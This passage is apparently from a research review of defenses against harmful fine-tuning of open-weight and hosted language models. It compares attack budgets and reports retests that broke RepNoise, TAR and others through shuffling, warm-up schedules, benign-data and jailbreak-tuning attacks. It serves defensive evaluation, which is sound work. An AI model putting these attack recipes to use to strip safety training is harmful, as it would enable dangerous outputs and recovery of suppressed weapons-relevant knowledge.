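For the undefended model and for Vaccine, these figures don't support the claim that a larger rate is necessary. Their accuracy stops improving at $10^{-5}$, so a provider that chose this rate would lose almost no accuracy. Lisa, which holds the model near its aligned weights, needs a rate of $10^{-4}$ to learn the mathematics about as well as the others, and at that rate it loses most of its protection. Much of Lisa's apparent safety at small training budgets came from having learned little. When training at $10^{-4}$ went from five passes to ten, its accuracy rose from 4.5 to 21.7 and its harmful score rose from 54.8 to 71.5.

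But the table shows that $10^{-5}$ is not a safe rate in general. At that rate, the undefended model in the Antidote experiment scored 80.1, against 23.2 for GSM8K in the *Booster* paper. The Antidote experiment used 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100, and its model was much less safe to begin with. It answered about half of the harmful prompts even after fine-tuning on film reviews alone. LoRA at rank 256 may have contributed too. A provider can keep the learning rate low, but it can't easily stop customers from uploading more data.

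### Larger uploads

*Booster* tests larger uploads by varying only the number of examples, $n$, with SST-2 as the benign task. It keeps the harmful ratio at 10%, the learning rate at $1 \times 10^{-5}$ and the number of passes at 20.

| | $n = 500$ | $n = 1{,}000$ | $n = 1{,}500$ | $n = 2{,}000$ | $n = 2{,}500$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
| Optimizer steps | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
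| **Harmful score** | | | | | |
| SFT baseline | 13.6 | 33.7 | 63.9 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| RepNoise | 13.3 | 32.1 | 58.2 | 68.6 | 73.1 |
| Vaccine | 4.5 | 28.3 | 53.6 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| Lisa | 10.6 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 46.7 | 51.5 |
| Booster | 3.8 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 33.6 | 50.9 |

Huang and colleagues summarize this as an average reduction of 28.76 points for Booster, which is correct but doesn't show that the defenses weaken as the upload grows. Booster removed 75% of the baseline's harmful answers at the default size and 32% at $n = 2{,}500$. Vaccine removed two thirds of them at $n = 500$ and almost none at $n = 2{,}500$. An upload of 2,500 examples is not large, and the attacker in this experiment still has no control over the training. The defenses therefore already weaken under the conditions of a fine-tuning service, as critics predict they will for released weights.

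Increasing $n$ adds both harmful examples and optimizer steps, so this table cannot show which causes the damage. Comparing it with the harmful-ratio results gives a rough answer, because some runs in the two sets have the same number of harmful examples but different numbers of optimizer steps.

| Harmful examples | Optimizer steps | SFT baseline | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 13.6 | 3.8 |
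| 50 | 2,000 | 21.9 | 4.8 |
| 150 | 2,000 | 49.3 | 14.2 |
| 150 | 3,000 | 63.9 | 20.1 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 61.7 | 25.5 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 74.0 | 33.6 |

In each pair, both runs use the same number of harmful examples and repeat each one 20 times. The longer run only adds film reviews and the training steps they require, yet it produces the more harmful model in every pair. This may be because AdamW rescales its steps, so a batch with one harmful example may change the model nearly as much as a batch with two.

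Booster's score rises by 25.3 points between the default attack and the one with $n = 2{,}000$. Doubling the harmful examples without adding steps accounts for 17.2 points, and doubling the steps accounts for the other 8.1. This split is approximate because each figure comes from a single run and nobody ran 100 harmful examples for 4,000 steps. It suggests that the number of harmful examples and the number of steps both matter, and that the number of examples matters more in this range.

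Neither table separates the effect of new harmful examples from the effect of repeating old ones, because the model always makes 20 passes over the data. Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition by varying the number of passes from 10 to 100. Booster's harmful score rose considerably with more passes, and it also rose quickly with the learning rate. The harmful score of their own defense, Antibody, stayed below 10% at every number of passes, and the defense began to weaken markedly only at a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-4}$. This is good evidence for a provider, but Antibody works partly by reweighting the customer's examples during fine-tuning, and someone who has downloaded the weights would leave that step out.

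A provider that controls the training can probably also limit the rise in harmful score from larger uploads, with some loss of accuracy on the customer's task. On GSM8K, Booster's harmful score rose from 3.6 at $n = 500$ to 38.5 at $n = 2{,}000$. Aligning the model with Booster and then fine-tuning it with Lisa kept the score between 1.4 and 2.1 over the same range, though accuracy at $n = 2{,}000$ was 16.1%, against 21.3% for Booster alone. The paper doesn't report the same test on SST-2, where Lisa alone held up much less well than it did on GSM8K.

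### A longer attack on defended chat models

Zloczower and colleagues tested six defenses against an attacker who controls the training and keeps training the model. They applied each defense to four chat models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. The defenses cover three of the four loss templates in their survey of such methods. Four of the defenses are Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP and Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (VAA). The fifth, SDD, trains a model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that later harmful training should damage its ability to follow instructions. The sixth, SAM-unlearning, trains a model to forget harmful answers even when its weights are slightly disturbed.

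The attack used 9,000 harmful question-answer pairs from BeaverTails and no benign data. The team trained with LoRA for three passes over the data in batches of eight, or 3,375 steps, and ran every attack at peak learning rates of $10^{-5}$, $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. Testing six defenses on four models at three learning rates took 72 runs, and attacking the undefended models took 12 more.

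During each run, the team saved the model at 21 points, close together at the start and further apart later. They measured two things at each point:

- Harmfulness was the average StrongREJECT score (from 0 to 1) on 1,000 BeaverTails prompts that the attack had not used.
- Capability was the average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions from four standard tests of knowledge and common sense.

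This attack has about 1.7 times as many steps as the one in the *Booster* paper, but the model processes 27,000 harmful examples, counting repeats, instead of 2,000. The learning rates are harder to compare. In this attack, the rate rises to a peak and then falls, averaging about half the peak. At the lowest setting, the number of steps times the average rate is about 0.017, slightly less than in the *Booster* attack. But this attack's LoRA settings multiply the added matrices by 2, compared with one eighth in *Booster*. A learning rate of $10^{-5}$ in one paper can therefore change a model much more than the same rate in another.

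In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. Some increase is expected after training on 9,000 harmful answers, and an increase of 0.022 is too small to be a concern, so the fact that every run showed an increase is not very informative by itself.

The defenses look worse when compared with undefended models. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. After three passes, neither the choice of defense nor having one at all made a practical difference. In most of the 72 runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, as it did in the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defenses mostly delay harmful fine-tuning, but in many of these runs there was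 little delay.

The attack often did not make the model less capable. For example, when Llama-2 defended with Vaccine was attacked, again at the highest rate, its harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

#### The exception and the damaged models

With VAA, Zephyr's harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any of the three learning rates. This is an exception, but the defense had damaged the model before the attack began, lowering its capability score from 0.664 to 0.425. After the attack at the highest learning rate, the score was 0.378. Most of the capability questions have four options, so guessing would score about 0.25. A developer who wanted people to use the model would be reluctant to release the defended version.

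Some other attacks raised harmfulness but also reduced capability. With VAA on Qwen3 at the highest rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, little better than guessing. CTRAP aims to make harmful training ruin the model, but on Zephyr capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501 while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, so the attacker kept a usable model. An attacker who noticed damage to capability could stop earlier or add ordinary examples to the training data, but the experiment didn't test whether either would help.

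#### What limits the result

Zloczower and colleagues used a single random seed for each run and took all the harmful data from one dataset. They used the same 600 questions to choose the configurations of four of the defenses and to measure capability afterwards. They tested none of the defenses that try to remove harmful information, such as RepNoise. They also point out that their attack stopped after three passes over 9,000 examples, so they can't say whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer one.

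For the first 1,125 steps of the experiment, every step brings eight new examples, so training time and the number of distinct examples increase together, as they do with $n$ in the *Booster* paper. Only training time increases after that, although this paper describes the whole experiment that way. Harmfulness mostly rose during the first pass through the data, so the experiment shows that these defenses fail against a larger attack, but it is weaker evidence that extra training alone defeats them. This paper's subtitle attributes the erosion to "continued training", which goes a little further than the design allows.

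### Giving the defender more steps

A defender can respond by preparing the model for longer attacks, as *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* does with a method called PATCHER. PATCHER simulates 300 harmful steps, compared with one in Booster, and records the total change in the weights. It then trains the model for 1,000 steps to keep giving safe answers when that change is added to its weights, and repeats the cycle 15 times. Reusing each simulated attack for many training steps reduces computation. In the paper's tests, PATCHER took 2.25 hours and Booster took 3.32.

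The paper also gives a theoretical reason for simulating longer attacks. Let $s$ be the number of simulated steps and $t$ the number in the real attack, which is at least as long. The defender trains on an approximate gradient. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the relative error of this gradient, compared with the one that would be right for the real attack, is at most about

$$\eta\, C_h\, t \;+\; \eta\, C_f\, G\,(t-s)$$

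Here $C_h$ and $C_f$ limit how sharply the harmful and safe losses curve, and $G$ limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. The second term shrinks as the defender simulates more steps, and it disappears when the simulation is as long as the attack. The first term grows with every step the attacker adds. The limit therefore gives less assurance as the attack gets longer, even to a defender who guesses its length correctly, but because it is an upper limit, it does not prove that protection must fail.

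The experimental results are partly encouraging. The attacker trained all the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$, using 200 harmful examples and 800 examples from GSM8K. The figures are attack success rates in percent, averaged over five seeds.

| | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 56.0 | 38.8 | 58.6 |
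| Booster | 57.4 | 43.4 | 63.9 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 |

PATCHER still protected against an attack almost seven times as long as the one it simulated. The defense improved quickly as the simulated attack grew from 50 steps to 300, then more slowly with further increases. Protection weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

Booster did no better than the undefended baseline, although this attack used the same number of steps and the same learning rate as the attack in Booster's own paper, and slightly fewer harmful presentations (1,600 against 2,000). This may be partly because another team implemented Booster on a much smaller model, but the attack also trained every weight. With LoRA at the same learning rate, the paper reports an average success rate of only 1.3% against the undefended model, so an attack's strength depends on which weights it can change as well as on its length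 and learning rate.

### Budgets in other papers

The *Booster* attack is not unusually short for the field. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares the largest attack in each of ten earlier papers that used fine-tuning to recover knowledge of dangerous biology from open-weight models. Four of these attacks ran for 20 training steps or fewer, and the other six ran for between 398 and 3,000.

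However, the number of steps alone is a poor measure of training, because batch sizes in these papers range from 1 to 128. The next table compares several training budgets.

| Attack | Distinct harmful examples | Batch size | Optimizer steps | Harmful examples processed, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Booster*, default | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| *Booster*, $n = 2{,}500$ | 250 | 10 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
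| PATCHER's test | 200 | 4 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Zloczower and colleagues | 9,000 | 8 | 3,375 | 27,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | up to 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The default *Booster* attack runs for four times as many steps as the longest attack Tamirisa and colleagues used against TAR, but the model may process about a thirtieth as many harmful examples. The TAR figure of 64,000 examples is an upper limit, because *Deep Ignorance* lists each paper's largest batch and longest run separately, and the two may come from different experiments. The listed run lengths are also how long the attackers trained, which can be much longer than they needed to.

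The examples also differ in length. O'Brien and colleagues trained on long passages of scientific text, totaling 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The *Booster* attack presents harmful examples 2,000 times, with answers averaging about 61 words, for a total of roughly 120,000 words.

O'Brien and colleagues needed such a large attack because their safeguard survived smaller ones. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out text about dangerous biology, and report that these models resisted all 10,000 steps. This makes it harder to argue that a long attack is an unreasonable test. But their safeguard works by keeping specialist knowledge out of the model, whereas Booster and Vaccine are meant to preserve the model's refusals. The same team also attacked a smaller model that other researchers had pretrained without toxic and harmful text. They trained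 it on 3,900 harmful requests and answers for 1,218 steps, and it was only slightly more resistant than an unfiltered model. They suggest that filtering may prevent harms that require precise information but not a willingness to comply. None of the experiments above produced a comparable result for refusals.

### Claims and outside tests

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that papers proposing defenses often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But when researchers other than the developers attack the same kinds of defense, the best ones last only around several hundred steps, as far as Casper and colleagues know. Models whose defenses survive repeated fine-tuning tend to have lost much of their general knowledge and fluency, which fits what happened with VAA on Zephyr.

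The gap is probably real, but comparing examples with steps makes it look larger than it is. At a batch size of 64, 300 steps process 19,200 examples, so a defense could fail after several hundred steps and still have resisted more than ten thousand examples. The observation is also not independent of *Deep Ignorance*, since O'Brien and Casper are the first two authors on both papers.

Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so it is unclear whether any resistance measured so far would stop a determined attacker. The fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* cost more, taking about 17 hours on two high-end graphics cards, but a small company or a well-funded individual could still afford them.

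They leave open whether a shortage of training data could limit attackers. This seems unlikely for ordinary harmful requests, because Zloczower and colleagues took their 9,000 examples from a public dataset. Specialist material is harder to get. The biology text that O'Brien and colleagues used, for example, is available only to people who apply for access.

A fairly small experiment could narrow the dispute over budgets. A team could train a defended model and its undefended counterpart, varying the number of harmful examples and the number of steps independently, and repeat the grid at several learning rates. On the hardware in the *Booster* paper, where 2,000 steps take six minutes, a grid of four example counts and four lengths of up to 20,000 steps, at three learning rates, would take about 22 hours of training per model. A provider could use the results to find the largest upload it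 could safely accept at its chosen learning rate. A developer planning to release weights would learn how much training makes the defended model as harmful as the undefended one, and could compare the cost of that training with what an attacker might be willing to spend.

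## One fixed attack or a search for the strongest one

An attacker who has the weights doesn't need a larger budget to do more damage. They can run an attack of ordinary size several times with different settings and keep the most harmful model. Let $A$ be the set of attacks they can afford, and $H(a)$ the harmfulness of the model after attack $a$. The standard experiment reports $H(a)$ for one attack that the developers of the defense chose. For released weights, the relevant quantity is the worst case:

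$$\max_{a \in A} H(a)$$

Even repeating a single attack can help the attacker, because fine-tuning involves chance. Training software usually shuffles the examples, and a different order produces a different model. If one run removes a safeguard with probability $q$, at least one of $n$ independent runs removes it with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. With $q = 0.3$ and five runs, that is about 83%. The attacker can find which run worked by asking each model a few harmful questions.

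### Retesting RepNoise and TAR

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues measured how much such variation matters for RepNoise and TAR. They attacked the defended models that the developers had released, consulted both teams, and mostly used the kinds of attack that the original papers claimed the defenses could resist.

#### Reshuffling the data

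In the RepNoise paper, Rosati and colleagues attacked a defended Llama-2-7B-Chat with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. After each of these six attacks, its average harmfulness score was between 0.08 and 0.13. The undefended model scored 0.47 after the mildest attack and 0.72 to 0.74 after the others. The attack code presented the examples in a fixed order and had the model always generate the most probable next word, so a second run would have given the same result.

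Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling, changed nothing else in the attack, and ran it five times at each setting. At the two higher learning rates, $6 \times 10^{-5}$ and $8 \times 10^{-5}$, the most harmful of the five defended models scored almost the same as the undefended model. The original scores fell within the new range, and Qi and colleagues reproduced them by removing the randomness. Rosati and colleagues had reported their result correctly, but an attacker needed only a few more tries to get a much more harmful model.

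*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* provides separate evidence. In its main results, RepNoise did better than BECON after 20 passes over the harmful data, but those results came from a single seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run). The paper repeats that comparison, and another at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, with three seeds. The figures are harmful scores.

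| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, 20 passes | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| BECON, 20 passes | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| RepNoise, $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| BECON, $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

RepNoise's lead over BECON after 20 passes was due to the random seed. At a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the two defenses are about equal on average, but an attacker who tried all three seeds and kept the most harmful model would reach 46.2 against RepNoise and only 34.3 against BECON.

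#### Recovering knowledge that TAR suppresses

The TAR tests measure knowledge rather than refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to do badly on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. On the biology questions, the original model scores about 71% and the defended one about 28%. An attack succeeds if fine-tuning brings the accuracy back up.

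Qi and colleagues reran four attacks from the TAR paper and added two of their own. All six ran for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

| Attack | Learning rate over time | Training text | Result in the TAR paper | Result in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, batch size 32 | Constant | Biology that TAR suppresses | Failed | Over 60% in the best of five runs |
| All weights, batch size 64 | Constant | Same | About 45% | Over 60% in the best of five runs |
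| All weights, batch size 64 | 30 steps of warm-up, then constant | Same | Failed | Over 60% in the best of five runs |
| LoRA, batch size 64 | Constant | Same | Largely succeeded | Largely succeeded |
| All weights, batch size 64 | 100 steps of warm-up, then a gradual decline | Same | Not tested | Succeeded consistently |
| All weights, batch size 64 | 100 steps of warm-up, then a gradual decline | Biology that TAR is meant to leave intact | Not tested | Largely succeeded |

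A software fault had hidden the variation between runs. Tamirisa and colleagues had set their data to be shuffled randomly, but the library that prepared it could use a fixed order instead or override their seed.

The retest also suggests why some of the original attacks failed. At a constant learning rate, the first few steps produced extremely large gradients and the loss shot up. Qi and colleagues suspect that these steps damaged the model so badly that it could no longer answer the questions. The loss fell smoothly when they used warm-up, a routine part of fine-tuning, to raise the learning rate from a tiny value over 100 steps and then lowered it gradually. This attack needed no more computation than the original ones.

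Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, report something similar. When an attack on TAR failed to restore the suppressed knowledge, the attacked model also did badly on unrelated questions. They consider this acceptable because preserving the model's abilities is the attacker's job. This damage defeats an attacker who tries only once, but not one who starts again and trains more gently.

#### Changing the training code

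Qi and colleagues also replaced each team's attack code with the standard fine-tuning program from Hugging Face, a company that distributes models and training software. The attacks became more reliable against both defenses, and they made the RepNoise model as harmful as an undefended one.

One likely reason is an error in the original RepNoise attack. Its code computed the loss on every token, including the padding that brings short examples up to a common length, so part of the training went into predicting padding. The new code computed the loss only on the answers.

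Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training program alone. However, their appendix shows that the new code also generated test answers with some randomness, while the old code always picked the most probable word, which could also have changed the scores. The change doesn't undermine the comparison between defended and undefended models, because both were run with the same code.

#### Changing the data

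In the original RepNoise experiment, 75.3% of the test items also appeared in the data used for the defense and the attack. Qi and colleagues built new sets, also from BeaverTails, with 4,986 attack examples, 699 test questions and no overlap. When they attacked the models with the Hugging Face program, they again found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

They then fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 examples that contained nothing harmful. One set trained the model to adopt the "absolutely obedient agent" identity from the 2023 paper, and another came from Alpaca. Each set restored much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions, using an amount of compute within the range of the original attacks.

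Rosati and colleagues claimed protection only against data from the same distribution as their own, so these attacks fall outside that claim. The attacks are still evidence against their explanation of how RepNoise works. If RepNoise had removed the harmful information from the model, training on data without that information should not have brought it back.

The same reasoning applies to TAR, where training on biology text that the model was never meant to forget restored most of its accuracy on the WMDP questions. That attack used nearly three times as much computation as the largest original attack, although Qi and colleagues say their new attacks add no noticeable computation.

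#### Changing the question format

An earlier release of the TAR model had a weakness that could be exploited without fine-tuning. The model scored close to chance on the standard test, which compares the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next word. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama-3's usual chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers extract the choice from each full answer, accuracy rose above 45%. They changed both the format and the scoring, so the increase cannot be attributed to the format alone.

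Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to their training data. The text meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained a lot of the material they were trying to suppress. They cleaned the data and released a new model without this weakness. But the new model answers even "What is microbiology?" with gibberish, and its accuracy on GSM8K is 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

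### How the developers replied

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted the main finding about TAR. In their revised paper, they repeat a 1,000-step attack with five shuffling orders and find the same variability. They explain that the software fault had limited their test attacks to data orders already used in TAR's training.

According to Qi and colleagues, the first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The revised version claims it only for hundreds of steps, and 500 is the default. At that length, Tamirisa and colleagues report that protection holds across shuffling orders for nearly all of their attacks. Over 26 attacks, each run with three seeds, the TAR model averages 35.2% on the biology questions, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 61.3% to 66.0% for four other defenses. The retests by Qi and colleagues all ran for 1,000 steps, so they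 don't refute the narrower claim.

An average across attacks understates the risk from an attacker who can choose the most effective one. In the first version of the TAR paper, 20 of the 28 attacks fine-tuned the model on the same biology dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, the method that worked, so they made up just 7% of the average. The revised paper acknowledges that TAR's resistance varies for methods such as LoRA and for some learning rates.

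Tamirisa and colleagues add that a defender can also search for strong attacks, and their results are a good reason to do so before release. One type of attack broke an earlier version of TAR by training first on harmless text and then on the suppressed biology, which brought accuracy back to 58.7% on average. After they added a 64-step version of this attack to TAR's training, accuracy after the full 500-step attack was only 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

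As Qi and colleagues note, Rosati and colleagues had already acknowledged in the RepNoise paper that high learning rates could break the defense. Rosati's 2026 paper on removing information is closer to the critics' position.

Huang and colleagues are more skeptical of the criticism. In their survey, they call the claims in this area "very controversial". They dismiss the failures as "corner attack cases", which is hard to defend because shuffling the training data and using warm-up are both normal practice.

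Even a customer of a fine-tuning service can resubmit the same data and may get a different order of examples, so the provider also needs to know how much results vary between random seeds.

Qi and colleagues compare a well-defined claim about a defense, which need not cover every attack, to the rating of a burglary-resistant safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Developers could make a similar claim about a fine-tuning defense, as long as they specify which attacks it covers and then search hard for the strongest of them.

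### Searching nine kinds of attack

Qi and colleagues looked for weaknesses in two defenses by hand. Hossain and colleagues automated the search in their TamperBench toolkit and applied it to many models. For each model, they try nine kinds of attack:

- Two train on harmless data, with LoRA or on all the weights, to imitate accidental damage.
- Three train on harmful data. One uses LoRA, one trains all the weights, and one uses multilingual examples.
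- Three use jailbreak-tuning, which trains on harmful examples whose prompts also contain a jailbreak, a trick for getting around refusals.
- One leaves the weights unchanged and disturbs the model's internal representations while it answers.

Released weights face threats other than fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning are also weak against attacks that don't use it.

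A search program tries 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model and an attack, which makes 360 trials per model. Hossain and colleagues then report the highest StrongREJECT score among the trials in which the model's general ability dropped by at most 10% relative to its level before the attack. They measure this ability on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects. A model that started at 0.45 would have to stay at or above 0.405.

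Without this limit, when the search trained all of Qwen3-8B's weights, the settings that made the model most harmful also reduced its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

Picking the highest of many scores inflates the result a little, because which trial scores highest depends partly on chance. This affects defended and undefended models alike, so it matters less when comparing them.

#### Results on released models

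The team tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the defenses' developers released. For every model, at least one attack scored above 0.74 without exceeding the limit on lost ability. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90.

Jailbreak-tuning with prompts that set instruction-following against refusal was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. But ordinary LoRA training on harmful data averaged 0.81, so an attacker would lose little by using it instead. Both averages reflect the strength of the attack and the benefit of searching for its best settings, so they don't show how much the search contributed.

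The attacks don't require much data either. In a smaller test on two undefended models, the team tried 30 combinations of settings for a LoRA attack with 64 harmful examples, fewer than the default *Booster* attack uses. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93.

Among the defended models, TAR did best in the worst case, scoring 0.12 lower than the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But its MMLU-Pro score was 0.18 even before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Wrongly formatted answers caused part of this loss, though most of it remained when another language model graded the answers. Hossain and colleagues measure lost ability from each model's own starting point, so an attacked TAR model could also stay within their limit while being far less capable than an attacked Llama.

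CRL, which trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless text apart, gave more useful protection against accidents. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the CRL model averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Under the malicious attacks, both averaged 0.85. A developer could reasonably use CRL to guard against careless users, but it would add almost no protection against deliberate misuse.

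#### Results on rebuilt defenses

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven alignment-stage defenses and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the default settings from the original papers. They then ran the same search against the defended models.

| Defense | Effect on the average score after malicious attacks | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | Not the main problem |
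| TAR | From 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no effect on the other two models | Varies by model |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Still at least 0.70 on the Llama models | MMLU-Pro falls from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 on the Llama models |

RSN-Tune adjusts only the neurons that matter most for safety, CTRL trains on a curated set of answers, and T-Vaccine is a version of Vaccine that perturbs only selected layers.

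The damage to the Llama models may come from the choice of data or the training settings rather than from CTRL's curation, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct did just as badly when Hossain and colleagues trained it on the same mix of data without curation. The T-Vaccine paper measured ordinary ability only after fine-tuning on a customer's task, which can miss such damage.

A supporter of these defenses could object that the test was unfair, because developers designed several of them for weaker attacks and the default settings may not suit newer models. Hossain and colleagues ran another experiment to address this objection.

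### A tuned defense against weak and strong attacks

For this experiment, the team limited a LoRA attack to at most 64 training steps and made only 2% of its data harmful. They gave the defenses a better chance by tuning them against this weakened attack, separately for each of the three models:

1. They searched 40 combinations of settings to find the version of the weakened attack that did the most harm to the undefended model.
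2. They held that attack fixed and searched the defense's settings for those that left the model least harmful afterward.
3. They searched again for the best settings of both the weakened attack and the full-strength LoRA attack, this time against the tuned defense.

The last step, in which the attacker gets another chance to adapt, matters most because a defense tuned against one fixed attack might protect only against that attack.

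The team did this for Booster and for TAR-V, a version of TAR taken from the T-Vaccine code. They report these improvements under the weakened attack:

| Defense | Model | StrongREJECT score before | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster | Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR-V | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Hossain and colleagues present these drops as gains from tuning, so the earlier scores probably come from the defenses at their default settings, not from undefended models. Either way, 0.07 is a very low score after a search over attack settings.

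Every defended model scored at least 0.82 against the full-strength LoRA attack, whether or not the team had tuned the defense. That includes the Booster model that scored 0.07 under the weakened attack.

#### For a fine-tuning service

The score of 0.07 is better evidence for Booster than the fixed attack in its own paper. Another team measured it on a newer model, after the attacker had adapted to the defense. A defense can also look worse than it is under default settings. Tuning the settings reduced the damage to ordinary ability in five of six cases. For example, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the drop in MMLU-Pro score from Booster shrank from 0.14 to 0.08.

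A 2% share of harmful data is plausible for an upload that has passed through a filter, but the limit of 64 steps is less plausible. With 1,000 examples in batches of 16, one pass takes 63 steps, and the standard experiment makes 20 passes. A provider that stopped every job after 64 steps would leave many customers with a poorly trained model.

The benefit also varied between models. A score of 0.41 on Llama-3-8B would worry most providers, and even after tuning, a drop of 0.08 from a starting score of about 0.45 is a lot to impose on every customer. A provider would have to repeat the tuning on its own model before relying on the result.

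#### For released weights

The same experiment supports the critics more directly. A developer who tested the tuned Booster on Qwen3-8B only against the weakened attack would accurately report a score of 0.07, but would learn almost nothing from it about what happens to the same weights when an attacker can use more steps and more harmful data.

The result doesn't show how strong an attack must be to defeat the defense, because the team tested nothing between the weakened attack and the full-strength one. It also can't show whether the number of steps or the share of harmful data matters more, because the two attacks differ in both. Tuning the defense against a stronger attack might have changed the point at which it fails.

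The two sides can use the same search if they agree on what an attacker may change. For a provider, the set $A$ contains different uploads, repeated jobs and any training settings that customers control. For released weights, it contains every way of training the model that someone can afford. The groups that publish these defenses could search either set. The second stage of the *Booster* experiment takes six minutes, so 40 trials would take four hours.

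## Models that researchers align themselves

A harmful score depends on both the attack and the model being attacked. The *Booster* team starts from a base model and aligns it with 5,000 supervised examples, while most other researchers start from a finished chat model, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their survey. A company that sells fine-tuning would also start from a thoroughly trained chat model, so it needs to know whether results from a lightly aligned model apply to its own model.

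### Reasons to start from a base model

In the survey, Huang and colleagues give three reasons for researchers to align the model themselves when testing an alignment-stage defense. Such a defense is meant to become part of safety alignment, which every provider has to do, so it makes sense to test it during that step. Researchers can also track the model's loss on the alignment data. Finally, outsiders don't know everything a vendor did to a chat model, so a defense tested on one might seem to work only because of some unknown step in the vendor's training. For defenses applied during or after fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues consider a chat model the simpler choice.

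An alignment-stage defense can also be applied to a finished chat model, so the first reason is weaker than it looks. The TAR, RepNoise and SDD papers all apply their defenses to chat models. SDD trains a model to give irrelevant answers to harmful requests. *SDD* (2025) tests the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already been through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and compares the method with Booster and T-Vaccine.

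When the group fine-tuned its aligned model on mixtures with more harmful data, the loss on the alignment examples rose, which suggested that the model was forgetting them. In a model that had never been aligned, this loss started high and stayed high. A team that starts from a vendor's chat model can compute its loss on any safe answers, but not on the vendor's alignment data unless the vendor releases it.

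The worry about unknown steps is the best of the three reasons. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of how models revert after fine-tuning, also uses base models to rule out effects of earlier alignment such as RLHF. But a defense has to work in a provider's own pipeline, which will contain many steps that the *Booster* experiment leaves out. Omitting those steps makes it easier to tell what caused a result, but it also makes it less certain that the result applies to a real product.

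### What a production pipeline adds

*HarmRLVR* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning attacks, contrasts the few dozen examples that can undo safety alignment with the roughly one million needed to create it. Production alignment also differs from researchers' own in the kind of training involved. Llama-2-7B-Chat went through supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF on several collections of human preferences, covering both helpfulness and safety.

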